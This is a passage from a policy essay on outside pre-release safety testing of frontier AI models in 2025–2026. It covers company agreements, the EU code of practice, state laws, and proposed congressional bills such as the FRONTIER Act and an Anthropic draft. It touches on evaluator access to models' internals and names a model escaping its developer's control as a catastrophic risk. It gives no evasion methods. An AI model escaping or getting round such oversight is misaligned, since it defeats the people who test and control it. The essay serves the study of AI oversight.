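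The agreements of May 2026 are more telling because no summit was due. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in American policy after that. The Trump administration had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to override state safety laws, but its officials now began to take the risks seriously. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements within weeks, and by June the government was pressing Meta to sign too.

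The September accord followed the same pattern. Six companies signed it after a meeting with President Trump, who called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was "a start". The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Stan reports that, besides promising to hire auditors, each company agreed to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January. None of the deadlines requires an auditor to finish its work, so a company could meet them all without having been audited.

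Official pressure can also reduce access, as when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain. Such pressure also didn't start outside testing, because OpenAI and Anthropic let ARC test their models in early 2023, before any of these requests.

So the claim about a norm is partly right. OpenAI and Anthropic showed that outside testing was possible, which probably made it easier for governments to ask other developers for it. But most of their rivals signed agreements with governments only after officials took an interest. The companies under the least pressure from the British and US governments, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have reported no outside tests.

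### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to disclose whether outsiders tested its model, or it can require the developer to give outsiders access to test it. A developer can comply with a disclosure requirement by reporting that nobody tested the model.

| Measure | What a developer must do about outside evaluators | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Have them assess the model, with two exceptions | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
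| California, SB 53 | Disclose how far they were involved | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Disclose how far they were involved | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Commission a yearly audit | 2028 |

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can meet those duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. A company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

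Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signatories are exempt if the model has already been proven comparably safe, or if they made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed.

Appendix 3.4 covers what evaluators need, including adequate time and access. That access can include the least protected version of a model, its chains of thought, its activations, its gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output) and its logits (the scores it uses to pick each word).

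The European code goes further than the White House and Seoul commitments on the timing of tests. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It may run lighter tests at other times, and only those are exempt from the rules in Appendix 3. An outside evaluation would therefore normally have to come before release.

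By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models, and recalls among the Commission's enforcement powers. The power to request access matters most here, because the Commission can use it on companies that never signed the code.

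California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much third-party evaluators took part. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

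Of the three state laws, only the Illinois one requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), which said the governor would probably sign it soon after June. He appears to have done so, since later accounts list it with the California and New York laws. An audit is a stronger check than a disclosure, but the audits are yearly and not tied to releases, so a developer could launch several models between audits.

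The developers that had stayed out of pre-release testing by outsiders did not join when the European duties began. xAI mentioned no outside tests for Grok 4.1, which it released three months later, and Mistral mentioned none for Large 3. Either company may have qualified for an exception, and neither could yet be penalised. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, used eight outside organisations to test Muse Spark.

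California's law, SB 53, fits Meta's behaviour better. Meta disclosed no outside tests of Llama 4 in April 2025, but disclosed some for Muse Spark a year later, three months after the law took effect. The law may have encouraged this, though Muse Spark was also a much more capable model. A disclosure rule can encourage outside testing because a company may prefer hiring a tester to reporting that it used none.

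It is too early to judge the laws properly. In December 2026, European enforcement was four months old, and the duties in New York and Illinois hadn't started. A company may also prepare for a law before it takes effect, or agree to an official request in the hope of avoiding a law, so the influence of government requests is hard to separate from that of the law.

### Does access matter if the developer decides?

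Under voluntary testing, a developer still chooses whether to release its model, whatever its reason for taking part. Transformer argues that testing is limited if evaluators can't verify that a model is safe and the company has no obligation to listen to them. In the clearest example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could check the repaired safeguards.

The objection is right about who holds the power, but outside testers have still often changed what a developer released, as they did with OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025. The companies wanted those flaws fixed as much as the testers did, so nobody needed the power to compel them.

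The difficult cases are those where acting on a test result would delay a launch. Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model days later. No publicly recorded outside test has led a developer to cancel a release. Voluntary access therefore seems to improve safeguards considerably but do very little to stop the release of a model that an evaluator considers too dangerous.

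Compulsory testing wouldn't by itself make developers act on the results. A law could require OpenAI to give UK AISI every model a month before release and still leave OpenAI free to ignore what the institute found. To prevent that, the law would also have to specify what happens after a bad result and who decides.

### The case for and against a legal duty

Supporters of mandatory testing can point out that voluntary testing has not covered every developer and that xAI has reported outside tests for only some of its models. A company can also withdraw access it has given before, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

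Competition is another reason. A developer that waits three weeks for an evaluator may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a rule that applies to both removes that disadvantage. Duball quotes remarks to NPR by Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who blames "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions by developers and wants regulation and legal liability to change them.

One argument for keeping testing voluntary is that the field changes quickly. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A test written into law in 2026 could be useless by 2027, and a company that had passed it could still claim official approval. President Trump made a cruder version of the argument after the September meeting, saying it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models.

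A legal duty also needs people who can carry it out. The chairs who drafted the European code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They cited UK AISI as an example because it had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it had no regulation to enforce. A regulator with legal powers but too few experts might learn less about a model than UK AISI learns through voluntary access. Even under the voluntary system, METR has turned down work for lack of capacity.

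A government that can block dangerous models could also misuse that power by blocking models from companies it dislikes or trading its approval for favours. American developers have reason to worry about this after the export controls of June 2026 and the secret framework that followed.

The first objection is a much stronger argument against writing particular tests into law than against requiring developers to give a qualified outsider access. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly prefers a law that licenses independent verifiers to one that sets detailed technical standards, because verifiers can update their methods without waiting for legislators. The worry about abuse is more serious, and is a reason to define the blocking power narrowly and let courts review its use. But the current American arrangement of unpublished rules and informal requests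 does little to protect companies from arbitrary treatment either.

An American law could require OpenAI and Meta to submit their models for testing, but it couldn't stop DeepSeek from publishing a model's weights in China.

### The proposals before Congress

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to make testing mandatory. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal would require independent safety tests of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold the EU uses. It would also give the government legal authority to block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks.

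Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, after circulating an earlier draft in June as part of the Great American AI Act. The bill would have the Department of Commerce license "independent verification organizations" and require each very large developer to retain one. The verifier would continually assess whether the company's safety framework, governance and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

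The bill required companies to give outsiders access, but this duty centred on how a company manages risk and didn't require testing each model before launch. The bill also let the commerce secretary suspend a model by emergency order if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation.

OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, but some in the industry objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its rules on sharing data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Others disliked its override of state laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed that override.

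On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. The evaluators would have to register with the Department of Commerce and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

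The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

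Critics objected mainly that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. A mandate on those terms could produce worse evaluations than the voluntary system, in which METR and Apollo at least have reputations to protect.

The other complaint was about how a court would decide whether to block a model under the draft. The court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, concluded that the draft arguably made it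 harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He also credited the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's June proposal into legislative language and left out some things the company ultimately wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this unconvincing, arguing that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. Cimino also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

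The court-order requirement is easier to defend than its critics acknowledge, because the draft would probably have prevented a repeat of June's export controls, which the government imposed without going to court. But a court can guard against arbitrary decisions without being legally required to weigh mainly one side's losses. The fear of abuse also doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves.

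By early December, members of Congress had put forward two new proposals and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, and the table also includes the two earlier texts.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | How the government could block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency order from the commerce secretary | Overrides many |
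| Anthropic draft, October | Self-certified private evaluators | Court order | Overrides many |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | Through a new regulator in Commerce | Keeps them |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | By refusing the approval needed for release | Keeps them |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | Decision by the commerce secretary | Keeps them |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing advanced models without approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of these proposals under which the government would do the testing itself. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which would cover the period that METR and Apollo have worried about most.

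The prospects of all three are uncertain. Talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and President Trump still opposed federal legislation when the companies signed his accord. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Its emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers could keep deciding for themselves who tests their models before release until the middle of 2028.
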